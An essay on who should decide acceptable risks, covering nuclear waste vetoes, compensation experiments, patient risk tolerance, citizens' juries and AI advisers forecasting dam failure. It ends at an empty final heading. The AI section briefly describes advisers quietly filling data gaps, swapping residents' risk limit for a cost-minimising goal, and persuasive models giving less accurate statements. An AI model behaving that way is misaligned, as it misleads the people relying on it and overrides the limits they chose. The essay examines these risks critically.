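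Parliament can control an agency without reversing each decision, by changing the limit for future decisions or replacing the agency's leaders. Courts in Britain and the United States can also strike down a decision if the agency broke the law, ignored important evidence or acted unreasonably. Judges don't normally ask whether they would have chosen the same level of risk, so an agency that follows the rules can still do something most of the neighbours oppose.

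In most countries, the strongest of these powers belong to national politicians and judges. The people beside a plant can vote in a general election or go to court if they can afford it, but they usually can't change the limit or dismiss the regulator themselves. A government could give them more control without asking them to run the plant. For example, it could let them vote every five years on how much chlorine the company may store, up to a national maximum. It could also pay for an engineer of their choice to inspect the site, and give them the right to an early vote if the engineer found more chlorine than they had allowed.

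## What happened when people at risk were given the final say?

Several governments have let people living near a proposed dangerous site refuse it, most often when they needed somewhere to bury nuclear waste. Spent reactor fuel stays hazardous for at least 100,000 years and few people want it near their homes, so these cases are a good test of whether a local veto blocks every project.

### Two municipalities that said yes

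Sweden's government may permit a nuclear facility only if the local municipal council approves, according to *The licensing process* by the Swedish National Council for Nuclear Waste. SKB, the waste company that Sweden's nuclear operators jointly own, first looked for volunteer municipalities in the thinly populated north. In local referendums, 71 per cent of voters in Storuman said no in 1995, and 54 per cent in Malå said no in 1997. Neither vote was legally binding, but SKB left both places. It then concentrated on municipalities that already had nuclear facilities, and on their neighbours.

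Two of these, Östhammar and Oskarshamn, let SKB investigate their rock in detail. In 2009 SKB chose Forsmark, next to Östhammar's nuclear power station, because the rock there was drier and had fewer fractures. SKB had therefore narrowed its search to places that consented before it chose between them on geology. *Development and implementation of stakeholder engagement strategies from a governance perspective* (Pettersson, 2025) describes how the law had once worked against this approach. A 1977 act required "absolute safe" disposal, which pushed engineers to look for the best site in the country. After Parliament dropped the word "absolute" in 1984, engineers could also consider whether local residents wanted the waste.

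Östhammar's council approved the repository in October 2020 by 38 votes to 7, according to MKG's *Östhammars community tells the government they accept the repository for spent fuel*. In the municipality's annual poll that year, 82 per cent of respondents were in favour, according to *Swedish community votes 'yes' for a Geological Disposal Facility*. But residents never voted on it. The council had planned a referendum for March 2018 but cancelled it a few weeks beforehand, according to SKB. Åsa Lindstrand, a local tax consultant who opposes the repository, told Swissinfo in *Will nuclear waste ever be as welcome in Switzerland as it is in Sweden?* that she had wanted a referendum even though she knew most people approved.

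The council was also less cautious than some experts. SKB plans to seal the fuel in copper canisters, and scientists disagree about how fast copper corrodes underground. In January 2018 the radiation safety regulator recommended a permit, but an environmental court wanted more evidence that the canisters would last, according to a Swedish Courts record. Some councillors asked why the municipality wouldn't wait for the results of a corrosion experiment. The majority went ahead anyway, and the national government approved the project in January 2022. Six environmental organisations unsuccessfully challenged the approval in court, and SKB broke ground in January 2025.

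Pettersson, an official at the regulator, notes that the Swedish government can formally override a municipality's veto if no willing municipality has a suitable site. The government has said it will not do this for spent fuel, so Östhammar's power depended partly on a political promise.

Finland's Nuclear Energy Act of 1987 gave the host municipality an absolute veto, but only at the first stage, when the government decides whether a project is in the interest of society. The council of Eurajoki, which already had a nuclear power station, approved a spent fuel repository by 20 votes to 7 in January 2000. Parliament agreed the following year by 159 to 3. On 22 October 2026, the government granted the developer, Posiva, the world's first operating licence for such a repository. Posiva may dispose of up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium, though World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate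 Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) reports that it can't begin until the regulator makes a final inspection.

Eurajoki therefore consented 26 years before the licence. The regulator and its outside experts have spent more than 250 person-years on the project since 2000, according to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026), so the councillors voted before most of that work was done. Östhammar's council voted after the Swedish regulator had endorsed the site. The Swedish order seems better to me, because a municipality that can refuse only at the beginning can't respond to anything the experts find later. In both countries the neighbouring municipalities could comment but not veto, and people who will be born after the last tunnel closes in the 2120s could do neither.

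### Which neighbours count?

In 1985, the government of Nidwalden, a small Swiss canton, invited the national waste company Nagra to study Mount Wellenberg as a site for low- and intermediate-level waste. The government consulted neither the cantonal parliament nor the public. Opponents responded by winning a cantonal veto, and the canton voted on the project twice. *Technical safety vs. public involvement?* (2010), a study of the dispute, gives the results.

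| Voters | In favour, 1995 | In favour, 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Wolfenschiessen, the host village | 55.3 per cent | 55.6 per cent |
| Dallenwil, next to the host village | Under 40 per cent | 37.1 per cent |
| Canton of Nidwalden | 48 per cent | 42.5 per cent |
| Engelberg, next to the host village but in another canton | No vote | No vote |

The village that would have hosted the repository voted for it in both 1995 and 2002, and the canton overruled it each time. Dallenwil's residents expected traffic and noise during construction, but in 1995 Nagra had offered compensation only to the host village. Before the 2002 vote, Nagra extended the payments to the whole canton and to Engelberg. It also promised to make the waste retrievable and asked permission only for an exploratory tunnel. Yet in a later survey, just 6 per cent of people who had voted no in 1995 said they had voted yes in 2002.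 Many residents resented being asked to vote again.

At Wellenberg, the village would have accepted the nuclear waste and the federal government wanted the project to go ahead, but the canton refused. All three could claim to speak for the people affected. The nuclear industry complained, Swissinfo reported, that a canton with 28,000 eligible voters could decide for the whole country. Parliament then took the veto away from the cantons, and any future site can now face a national referendum instead.

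A similar dispute in north-west England left the risk where it was. The British government had agreed to keep looking in west Cumbria for a site for a deep nuclear waste repository only if the county and at least one of two district councils said yes. On 30 January 2013, Copeland's executive voted 6 to 1 in favour and Allerdale's 5 to 2, but Cumbria County Council's cabinet voted 7 to 3 against. County councillors worried about the geology and about tourism in the Lake District. The search stopped, although 14 of the 24 councillors who voted wanted it to continue, and Britain still has no deep repository. Most of the country's high-level waste was already in surface stores at Sellafield, in Copeland. The county's decision protected its residents from a repository but left that waste with the people of Copeland, whose council had voted to look for somewhere deeper.

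Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization, which the nuclear companies fund, asked for communities willing to host a nuclear waste site in 2010 and heard from 22. By 2024, two areas of Ontario remained. In South Bruce, a farming municipality, residents voted 1,604 to 1,526 in favour. In the other area, the town of Ignace and Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation both agreed to continue, and the organization chose that area in November 2024. The site is about 40 kilometres from Ignace and outside the town's boundaries, although Ignace will receive C$170 million over 80 years. Eagle Lake First Nation, which says the site is on its territory too, went to court because the organization had not treated it as a host. Towns along the waste's transport route had no vote. The project must still pass federal assessment and licensing.

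The United States let states veto nuclear waste sites, but Congress could override the veto. In 1987 Congress told the Department of Energy to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada, a state with no nuclear power stations. When the president recommended the site in 2002, Nevada's governor objected. The House overrode the objection by 306 votes to 117 and the Senate by 60 to 39. Nevada's politicians and lawyers kept fighting, and in 2010 President Obama's administration abandoned the project. About 95,000 tonnes of spent fuel still have no permanent disposal site, according to Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026).

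Overriding Nevada didn't produce a repository, while Finland and Sweden, where municipalities could refuse, each have one ready or under construction. I wouldn't put much weight on this comparison alone, because Nevada had a powerful senator, Finland has far less waste, and people in Eurajoki were used to living beside reactors. But the comparison counts against the idea that taking away the local veto is the quick way to get a site.

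### Does money help?

The best-known evidence on paying people to accept a risk also comes from Wolfenschiessen. In a 1993 survey, before any of the votes, the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked 305 residents whether they would accept the repository in their community, and 50.8 per cent said yes. The question was then repeated with the addition that parliament would pay every resident a yearly sum, which varied between respondents from about $2,200 to $6,500. Acceptance fell to 24.6 per cent. Those who refused were offered more, up to $8,700, and only one person changed their mind.

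Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded in *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997) that the money had crowded out a sense of civic duty. A villager might accept the waste because the country needs to put it somewhere, but once somebody offers to pay him, he may see it as a bad deal. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) reports a smaller drop, from 41.0 to 27.4 per cent, in Frey and Oberholzer-Gee's second sample of 206 residents elsewhere.

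The design has a weakness, though, because everyone answered both questions in the same order and nobody heard only the paid version. A resident who had just agreed to the repository for nothing might reasonably wonder why the interviewer was now mentioning thousands of dollars. When Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked people whether they took the offer as a sign of greater danger, few said they did, but people may not know why they changed their answer.

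When the village actually voted, in June 1994, it approved an agreement that would pay it 3.5 million Swiss francs a year for 40 years, according to Année Politique Suisse. That was roughly 1,700 francs a year for each of its about 2,100 residents. In the vote on hosting the company that would build and run the repository, 63 per cent were in favour, according to the developer's own account, *Swiss underground L/ILW repository at Wellenberg*. The money may have felt less like a bribe because it would have gone to the village rather than to individuals, and the village had the highest tax rate in the canton. Even so, the survey results would have led people to expect the offer to lose.

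Simora, Frondel and Vance (2018) ran a better-designed test on a different hazard in *Does Financial Compensation Increase the Acceptance of Power Lines?* They asked 6,568 German households how they would vote on a new overhead power line nearby. Each household heard one randomly chosen version of the proposal: no payment, a payment to its community, or a payment to itself of €100, €250 or €500 a year. The difference between groups therefore shows the effect of the offer.

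Their model explains how offering payment could reduce support for the line. If a resident supports the line a little more strongly, it is slightly more likely to go ahead, and she is slightly more likely to be paid. A higher payment therefore gives her a stronger financial motive to support it. But each extra euro also weakens her wish to support the line for the common good. A higher payment raises her support only if it strengthens the financial motive more than it weakens her sense of duty. If money doesn't affect her sense of duty, a higher payment always raises her support.

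With no payment, 66.8 per cent would have voted for the line, compared with 62.6 per cent when households were offered a payment. That is a drop of about four percentage points, against 26 in the Swiss village. When Simora and colleagues left out people in cities, who are unlikely to get a power line next door, the drop was no longer statistically significant. Payments to the community made no clear difference. Of those who voted no after an offer, about 37 per cent agreed that they had taken the payment as a bad sign, while only 10 per cent said it was too low.

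*Nuclear waste in my backyard* (Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues, 2022), however, found in a randomised experiment that people were less willing to accept nuclear power if the waste might come to their area, but that economic incentives reduced this reluctance. A 1980 survey of rural Wisconsin also suggested that incentives could raise local support, though *Incentives and the Siting of Radioactive Waste Facilities* describes this evidence as limited. But in Nevada, *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* (Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues, 1990) found that opposition depended on how much people trusted the Department of Energy and how seriously they took the danger to future generations, and that offers of a yearly tax rebate did not significantly reduce it.

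I think the Swiss finding is real but often overstated. An offer of cash can put people off, particularly when it comes from someone they don't trust, but it doesn't usually halve support. Whether people who bear a risk are owed compensation is a separate moral question, and a payment can be fair even if it doesn't win any votes.

### Patients who wanted more risk

Wolfenschiessen and Copeland were willing to accept a risk that people further away refused. Patients have also been willing to accept drug risks that others, often doctors, considered unacceptable.

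In February 2005, the makers of natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, withdrew it three months after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved it. The disease attacks the nervous system and can gradually disable people. In a large trial, natalizumab had cut relapses by about two-thirds. But three people in the trials had developed PML, a rare brain infection that often kills or severely disables, and two of them had died. Investigators estimated the risk of PML at about one in 1,000 over 18 months of treatment.

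At a two-day FDA hearing in March 2006, patients described what the disease was doing to them and asked for natalizumab back. The agency's expert advisers voted 12 to 0 to recommend its return. In June 2006 the FDA allowed the drug back on the market, provided that every patient registered, learned about the infection and had regular checks.

The patients at the hearing had only a right to be heard, but once the FDA agreed, each could decide for herself whether to take the drug.

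Researchers have since tried to measure how much risk such patients would accept. In a study that F. Reed Johnson and colleagues published in 2009, 651 people with multiple sclerosis chose repeatedly between pairs of imaginary treatments. One might prevent more relapses but carry a higher risk of PML. From these choices, the researchers estimated how much each feature mattered to patients. For example, if a treatment's benefit adds 6 points to its appeal and each percentage point of yearly risk takes away 15, the two cancel out at a risk of 6/15, or 0.4 per cent a year. That is the patient's maximum acceptable risk for that benefit.

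On average, the patients would accept a 0.38 per cent yearly risk of death or severe disability from PML for a treatment that cut relapses from four to one and delayed the worsening of the disease from three years to five. That is between five and six times the risk that had led to natalizumab's withdrawal from the market, which was one in 1,000 over 18 months, or about 0.07 per cent a year. Patients who were taking natalizumab gave similar answers, though people might be more careful about a real drug than an imaginary one. Christoph Heesen and colleagues reported in 2010 on 69 of these patients and 66 neurologists, and found that 49 per cent of the neurologists would have stopped the treatment at a PML risk of two in 10,000 or more, compared with 17 per cent of the patients.

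Heesen and colleagues found that the difference between patients and neurologists did not come from their ability to calculate risks, and both groups overestimated how well the drug worked. The neurologists would feel responsible for an infection they had caused, whereas the patients had to live with the disease if treatment stopped. The patients were willing to accept more risk than the neurologists, which reverses the usual picture of laypeople demanding protection while experts tell them the danger is small.

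The FDA has also used patients' preferences in a closer decision. The Maestro implant sends electrical pulses to the nerve between the brain and the stomach to reduce hunger. In its main trial, people with a working implant lost 8.5 percentage points more of their excess weight than people with a dummy one, short of the target of 10. The FDA's advisers voted 5 to 4 that the evidence did not show the implant was effective, then 6 to 2, with one abstention, that its benefits outweighed its risks.

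The agency had meanwhile paid for a survey in which 540 obese Americans chose between imaginary weight-loss devices. In a 2015 paper on the results, Martin Ho and colleagues calculated that a relatively risk-tolerant patient would accept a one in 10,000 chance of death to lose about 10 per cent of her body weight and keep it off for five years. When the FDA approved the implant in January 2015, it said the survey had shown that some patients would accept the implant's risks for the weight loss they could expect. The survey didn't need to show that the average patient would accept them, because patients who objected to the risks could decline the operation.

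That reasoning doesn't apply to a shared risk, such as the risk from a chemical plant. The FDA also remained in charge, deciding which risks to ask about, whom to ask and how much the answers should count.

### A nation and a jury

Some countries have put a technical risk to a national vote. Austria had finished building its first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, by 1978, and its parliament let a referendum decide whether to switch it on. 50.5 per cent voted against, a margin of about 30,000 votes. Parliament then banned nuclear power, and the reactor has never produced electricity.

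Lower Austria, the province where the plant stands, narrowly voted yes but was outvoted. In Vorarlberg, at the other end of the country, 84 per cent voted no. An accident could have spread radioactive material a long way, so people in Vorarlberg had a real interest in the result, but hardly a greater one than people living a few kilometres from the reactor. Some voters may also have been judging something other than the reactor. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents a reason to vote no whatever they thought of nuclear power.

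Harvey Brooks, an American physicist and adviser on science policy, thought referendums were the wrong tool for such questions. Fiorino reports in *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process* that Brooks wanted the public to have time to study the evidence closely, to question experts, and to be shielded from lobbying. A lay jury met these conditions better than a referendum did.

South Korea tried something like this in 2017. President Moon Jae-in had promised to stop building two reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, but the work was more than a quarter finished. He handed the question to a citizens' assembly and promised to follow its decision. Organisers surveyed 20,000 people, chose about 500 of them to match the population, and gave this group a month of reading and online lectures. The 471 who completed the process then spent three days questioning experts from both sides.

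In the first survey, 36.6 per cent of the participants wanted to finish the reactors, 27.6 per cent wanted to stop and the rest were undecided. At the end, 59.5 per cent wanted to finish them and 40.5 per cent wanted to stop. Their scores on a short test of facts about nuclear power roughly doubled during the process. But 53 per cent also recommended that the country rely less on nuclear power in future, so they hadn't simply become supporters of the industry. The government resumed construction, against the president's earlier promise.

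This is encouraging evidence that ordinary people can learn about a technical risk and form a separate judgment on each question. It is much weaker evidence on whether risk bearers should decide. Ulsan, the city where the reactors were being built, has about 2 per cent of the country's population, so a representative group of 471 would include only about ten people from there. Most members would bear little of the danger but would share in the electricity.

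People who learn more about a risk don't always accept it. In 2016, South Australia asked a citizens' jury of more than 300 people whether the state should earn money by storing other countries' nuclear waste. After six days of evidence, two-thirds of them said it should not do so under any circumstances. They doubted the economic forecasts and the government's ability to manage the project, and many objected that Aboriginal communities had not consented. The state government dropped the plan the following year.

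### Would it have happened anyway?

Eurajoki and Östhammar are probably weaker evidence about the effect of vetoes than they seem. Both places already had nuclear power stations that supported local jobs, and residents knew people who worked there. In Eurajoki, spent fuel was already in temporary storage at the plant, so refusing a repository would not have removed it. Without a local veto, the Finnish and Swedish governments might well have chosen the same two places.

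The veto made a clearer difference in the places that said no. Without it, or the expectation of it, SKB might have kept drilling in Storuman and Malå, and Nagra would probably have dug its tunnel at Wellenberg. The municipalities that agreed had chosen to stay in the process for years, and the ones most opposed had left it or never entered. Volunteers should therefore be expected to approve at a high rate, even if most places would refuse. Canada has several thousand municipalities, and the 22 communities that came forward are a poor guide to how the others would vote.

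It is also hard to tell whether the veto made people trust the experts more. Pettersson argues that a veto gives the developer a strong reason to spend time and money on winning local trust, because it cannot proceed without the council's approval. This is plausible, and residents of Östhammar do credit a long and open dialogue. But nobody measured how much trust there would have been in the same town without a veto, and familiarity with the power station may explain much of the trust there. The two Wellenberg votes suggest that the developer's behaviour after a refusal matters too. SKB left Storuman and Malå when they said no. In Nidwalden, Nagra improved its plan and asked again, and the vote against it grew from 52 to 57.5 per cent.

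The patients were also a select group. People who travel to a hearing to ask for a drug are likely to be those it has helped or those running out of alternatives. Patients doing well on an older treatment have little reason to attend, and those who have died of the infection can't. Surveys reach a wider group, but the 69 patients Heesen and colleagues questioned had all already agreed to take natalizumab, so it isn't surprising that they accepted its risk.

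Natalizumab would probably have returned to the market without the testimony, since the trial results were strong and the advisers were unanimous. Patients' preferences may have mattered more for the Maestro implant, which had missed its target and divided the panel. But the advisers had judged that its benefits outweighed its risks before the FDA cited the survey.

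## Who decides when a machine predicts the outcomes?

Östhammar's councillors could question the engineers who told them how long the copper canisters would last. A council can now put similar questions to an AI adviser, an AI system that predicts the results of decision-makers' options or recommends one. If it predicts better than the engineers, the council has good reason to use its predictions. But the choices behind a prediction can determine how much risk people bear, even if nobody voted on those choices.

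Suppose a town lies below an old dam whose failure would flood several streets. The residents would have enough warning to leave, so they have voted for a fairly loose limit of a 0.5 per cent chance of failure in any year. If the risk is higher, the owner must widen the spillway, the channel that carries floodwater past the dam. The council asks an AI adviser whether the dam is within the limit.

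### From a question to a recommendation

Somebody first has to define failure. It might mean that the wall collapses, or it might include a flood that pours over an intact wall and into people's kitchens. If the council doesn't specify, the adviser will have to pick a meaning. AI systems have had trouble with this step. In trials described in Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, they wrote forecasting questions that relied on data that didn't exist, or that left unclear which outcomes would count as a yes. (Good Judgment sells forecasts by people, so it has a reason to point out such faults.)

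The adviser then needs data, and could use 60 years of rainfall records or only the last 20, which were wetter. If the gauge broke during one bad winter, the adviser might fill the gap with an average winter and not mention it. The council would see a precise estimate and have no reason to ask about the gauge.

Next, the adviser needs a model of future rainfall. Suppose experts disagree about whether the recent wet winters will continue. Both assumptions in the table are defensible, but one gives a result above the residents' limit and the other gives a result below it.

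| Assumption | Yearly chance of failure | Within the limit? | Chance of 20 years without failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall returns to its 60-year average | 0.3 per cent | Yes | 0.94 |
| The wet winters continue | 0.8 per cent | No | 0.85 |

The residents chose the limit, but whoever chooses the rainfall assumption decides whether the owner has to widen the spillway. The adviser could average the two estimates, but then it has to choose their weights. With equal weights, the average is 0.55 per cent and the dam is over the limit. If the wet assumption gets only a third of the weight, the average is about 0.47 per cent and the dam is within it. The dam goes over the limit when that weight passes 40 per cent, but a council that sees only the average won't know that the result depends on the weights.

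The dam's record hardly helps in choosing between the two assumptions. After 20 years without a failure, someone who began by thinking them equally likely would put the chance that the drier one is right at about 53 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent would take nearly 600 such years. Rainfall measurements would show much sooner which assumption was right, though perhaps not before the next big storm.

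If the adviser reports only "safe" or "unsafe", it must also decide how strong the evidence has to be, which is the problem of inductive risk again. If it recommends an action, it must also have a goal. Suppose widening the spillway would cost the equivalent of £1 million a year, and a failure would do £100 million of damage. Even if the annual chance of failure is 0.8 per cent, the expected damage is only £800,000 a year, so an adviser that minimises average cost will recommend leaving the dam alone, replacing the residents' limit on risk with its own standard. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) note in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* that no science can determine which goal the adviser should pursue.

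### Whose risk attitude?

Many residents would pay more than £800,000 a year to avoid a 0.8 per cent chance of a £100 million flood. The American philosopher Lara Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, defends a theory on which such caution is rational. For a gamble with two possible outcomes, her rule gives the value

worst + *r*(*p*) × (best − worst),

where *p* is the probability of the better outcome. The function *r* represents the person's risk attitude, by setting how much weight she gives to the chance of doing better than the worst.

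Two people might each be offered an even chance of gaining 200 or losing 100. For the first, *r*(*p*) = *p*, so only the average matters. The bet is worth −100 + 0.5 × 300 = 50, and this person accepts it. For the second, *r*(*p*) = *p*², so the bet is worth −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25, and this person refuses it. Buchak thinks both people are rational, although she would consider a person unreasonable if they never left home for fear of a car accident.

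AI systems can have something like a risk attitude too. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) separates how dangerous a model judges a situation to be from what the model then decides to do, and reports that some models go from judgment to decision consistently. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) compares several ways of changing a model's risk preferences and finds that further training works better than written instructions. A town that rents an AI adviser therefore gets whatever risk attitude the developer trained into the model, perhaps by accident.

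In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma asks whose attitude to risk an artificial agent should have, which she calls the moral proxy problem. The agent might stand in for its user, who would otherwise have made a single choice, or for the designers and regulators who settle thousands of similar choices at once.

In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue centre can send its only team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The second option saves 1.5 people on average, but Thoma thinks a human coordinator could prefer to save one for certain without being irrational or immoral.

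Suppose a designer must program the same choice for 100 such emergencies. Always playing safe saves 100 people. Always taking the chance saves 150 on average, and the probability that it saves fewer than 100 is below 0.5 per cent. From the designer's position, playing safe looks far too cautious. Designers usually build AI systems to maximise the average achievement of some goal, which in effect already favours the designer's view of the risk.

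Thoma finds serious problems with both options. If AI systems match their users' caution, more people will almost certainly die in total. If the systems follow the designer's attitude to risk instead, companies and governments gain control over choices that individuals used to make for themselves, and users must live with decisions they would never have made.

The person who bears the risk may be neither the user nor the designer. In another of Thoma's cases, a self-driving car can stay in its lane and perhaps hit a stumbling pedestrian, or change lanes and perhaps cause a crash that kills two people in another car. Its passenger is safe either way. If the passenger owned the car and could choose how cautious it should be, the decision would belong to the only person involved who was not at risk. Similarly, if the dam's owner pays for the adviser, an adviser that follows its user's risk attitude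 would adopt the owner's instead of the residents'.

### A hundred bets on a hundred people

The bet of $200 against $100 comes from the American economist Paul Samuelson, who recounts in *Risk and Uncertainty* that he offered it to some colleagues over lunch. One refused because he would feel the loss of $100 more than the gain of $200, but said he would accept if Samuelson promised him a hundred such bets. Together, the hundred bets have an expected gain of $5,000 and only about a one in 2,300 chance of losing money.

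Samuelson thought his colleague was inconsistent. If the colleague would refuse the bet however much he had already won or lost, he would refuse the hundredth toss after playing 99. By the same reasoning he should refuse the ninety-ninth, and so on back to the first. This proof assumes that he maximises average satisfaction, which Buchak's rule doesn't require. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², a single bet is worth −25 but the package of a hundred is worth about 4,150, so he could reasonably refuse the single bet and accept the package. Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, uses this to object that if rational people judge long courses of action as a whole, Buchak's theory gives almost the same advice as the ordinary one.

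But a designer's hundred bets may each affect a different person. About 50 people will gain 200 and about 50 will lose 100. The designer still expects a total gain of 5,000, but each person gets only one toss. If they all have *r*(*p*) = *p*², each would refuse the bet that the designer has accepted for them.

They could solve this by sharing the results. Each person would receive a hundredth of the total, which is 50 on average and very unlikely to be a loss. By the same cautious rule, that share is worth about 42, so all of them should accept. Samuelson made a similar point about insurance companies, which reduce each owner's risk by dividing it among more owners, not simply by insuring more ships. A designer who wants to use the hundred-bet argument should therefore arrange for the winners to compensate the losers. This works for flooded kitchens, but it can't compensate the people whom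 Thoma's rescue centre fails to save.

If gains and losses aren't shared, Buchak's theory gives a reason to reject the bets even from the designer's position. She argues that a society should weigh the fortunes of its better-off and worse-off members much as a cautious person weighs good and bad outcomes. If everyone starts out equally well off, and half end up with 200 and half with −100, applying *p*² to the distribution again gives −25 per person. Buchak (2026) has since argued that taking risks for another person is closely connected to distributing benefits among many. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, rejects her earlier argument, including its assumption that people choosing principles for society should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone.

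The hundred-bet argument also requires the bets to be independent. When the dam fails, it floods every street below it on the same day. If a hundred towns use the same adviser and it makes the same mistaken assumption about rain, all their dams may be less safe than the towns think. In the extreme case, one coin toss decides all hundred bets. The designer then has an even chance of gaining 20,000 or losing 10,000, which is worth −2,500 under the cautious rule. Having many users makes a designer's results more predictable only if the system's mistakes differ from place to place.

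### Choosing for people who disagree

Buchak thinks that when you take a risk on someone else's behalf, you should follow their attitude to risk if you know it, and otherwise use the most cautious attitude that a reasonable person might have. For example, suppose an acquaintance has a sore shoulder, and the cause is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle very painful, while ice would mildly relieve a pulled muscle and do nothing for a spasm. If you can't ask him, Buchak thinks you should use ice, even if you would try heat on yourself.

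*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) explains that philosophers disagree about which attitude to risk people should follow when they choose for someone else. Suppose a patient must either lose two years of life for certain or take a 10 per cent chance of losing 18, which is 1.8 on average. A doctor choosing for her could follow any rational risk attitude, including his own. He could follow one fixed attitude for all patients, or follow hers. The philosopher Luc Bovens thinks it reasonable to choose more cautiously for other people than they would for themselves.

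Deferring to everyone becomes difficult when a choice affects several people. For example, a coin toss might give Ann 200 and cost Bob 100 on heads, and do the reverse on tails. Both have *r*(*p*) = *p*², so both would refuse. Yet together they would gain 100 whichever way the coin lands. An official who defers to them must give up this certain combined gain, although one who cares about how they share it may not mind.

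The residents below the dam have already dealt with part of this problem by voting on a limit. It doesn't exactly match anyone's risk attitude, but they chose it by a procedure that could overrule some of them. The adviser should apply that limit and report the probabilities, without adjusting either to be more or less cautious. Buchak's cautious default is more useful where nobody has voted, but it is less clear that the default should cover the people who will live below the dam in 200 years. Mogensen disputes that respect for other people's risk attitudes requires caution when we choose for future generations.

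### Rule by algorithm

The Irish legal philosopher John Danaher worries that better predictions could make government less legitimate. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), he adapts Estlund's objection to rule by experts. The argument is roughly this:

1. Public decisions are legitimate only if the people they affect can understand the reasons for them and take part in making them.
2. As algorithms become more accurate, officials have more reason to follow them.
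3. People often can't understand how these algorithms reach their results.
4. So government by algorithm may become less legitimate even while its decisions improve.

The council below the dam would keep the formal right to decide, but if it always approved the adviser's recommendation, it would have little real authority. A councillor who wanted to disagree would need a reason, and she might struggle to find one because she would have read far less hydrology than the adviser.

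The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024) that anyone who exercises power with the help of predictive systems must be able to explain the decisions to the community as a whole, not only to the people they harm. Reasonably competent citizens should be able to tell that the people in power had the right to make a decision and followed a proper procedure.

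For the dam, residents need to know which rainfall records and assumptions about the future the adviser used, who approved those assumptions, and what would have changed the answer. No one has to trace a calculation through billions of numbers inside a neural network to tell them this, and an explanation that covered only the network's inner workings could omit all of it.

A defender of AI advisers can reply that human experts are opaque too. An engineer may be unable to explain why one dam worries him more than another. The council can't make him forget his first answer and start again, but it can rerun a machine as often as it likes, changing only the rainfall assumption or the limit. Residents could then see what follows from their own values instead of the developer's.

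This is an advantage, but telling a model to be more cautious is a poor way to use it. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) gave AI models instructions about risk in sealed-bid auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy in such an auction is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you, however you feel about risk. Yet telling models to avoid risk made them bid too little, and telling one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to seek risk made it bid far too much. The residents would do better to have the adviser report its probabilities and then apply their limit in a separate calculation that anyone can check.

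Rerunning a model also doesn't make it accountable in the way a human adviser is. A court can question an engineer under oath, and a professional body can expel him. A company may refuse to let residents examine its model, or may replace it before they ask for a rerun.

### How well the machines predict, and how people respond

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores predictions about events such as elections, conflicts and price changes. Always guessing 50 per cent earns 50 points, and perfect foresight earns 100. As Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, ordinary people average 62.8. Superforecasters, who have exceptional records of accurate prediction, score 68.9, and the best specialised AI systems score 68.8. The superforecasters answered different questions, in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for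 difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes the results as more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question in the summer 2026 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. That margin is far too small to rule out luck. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by about 20 points.

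A council would therefore be foolish to ignore AI forecasts, but these contests are a limited guide to how well AI can forecast dam risks. Good Judgment observes that most ForecastBench questions settled so far have short time horizons and plenty of data. Some models have also relied on other people's forecasts. When researchers showed GPT-4.5, an older model, the odds from prediction markets, it copied them almost exactly, but there is no active prediction market to supply such odds for one town's dam.

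Systems that make similar predictions can still act very differently. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four leading AI models forecast all 104 matches and place imaginary bets. The models named the same most likely result in 92 per cent of matches, but their returns ranged from a loss of 18 per cent to a gain of 10 per cent. Two advisers could likewise make the same prediction about the dam and recommend different things.

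Advice also changes what people believe. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) gave some of their 991 participants an AI assistant and found that it made their forecasts considerably more accurate. This was true even of an assistant they had told to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events happen. People can benefit from such advice on average without noticing its faults.

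Persuasion is a greater worry. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with AI models. The techniques that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their statements less accurate. A dam's owner could use a persuasive AI adviser to win support for a looser limit, and the vote would then reflect the residents' values less well.

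Some people would willingly let a machine decide. In a 2021 survey by IE University in Madrid, 51 per cent of Europeans supported giving some parliamentary seats to an algorithm. Under the weak form of the claim that risk bearers should decide, residents could authorise an AI adviser to set their risk limit, as they could an engineer. But a national survey doesn't show that the people below a particular dam have authorised one.

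Residents might also lose something by leaving all the forecasting to a machine. Harford notes that planning for possible futures brings experts and decision makers together to think them through, and that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. Residents who had argued over the rainfall records themselves might better understand what they were voting on.

### Keeping the limit in the residents' hands

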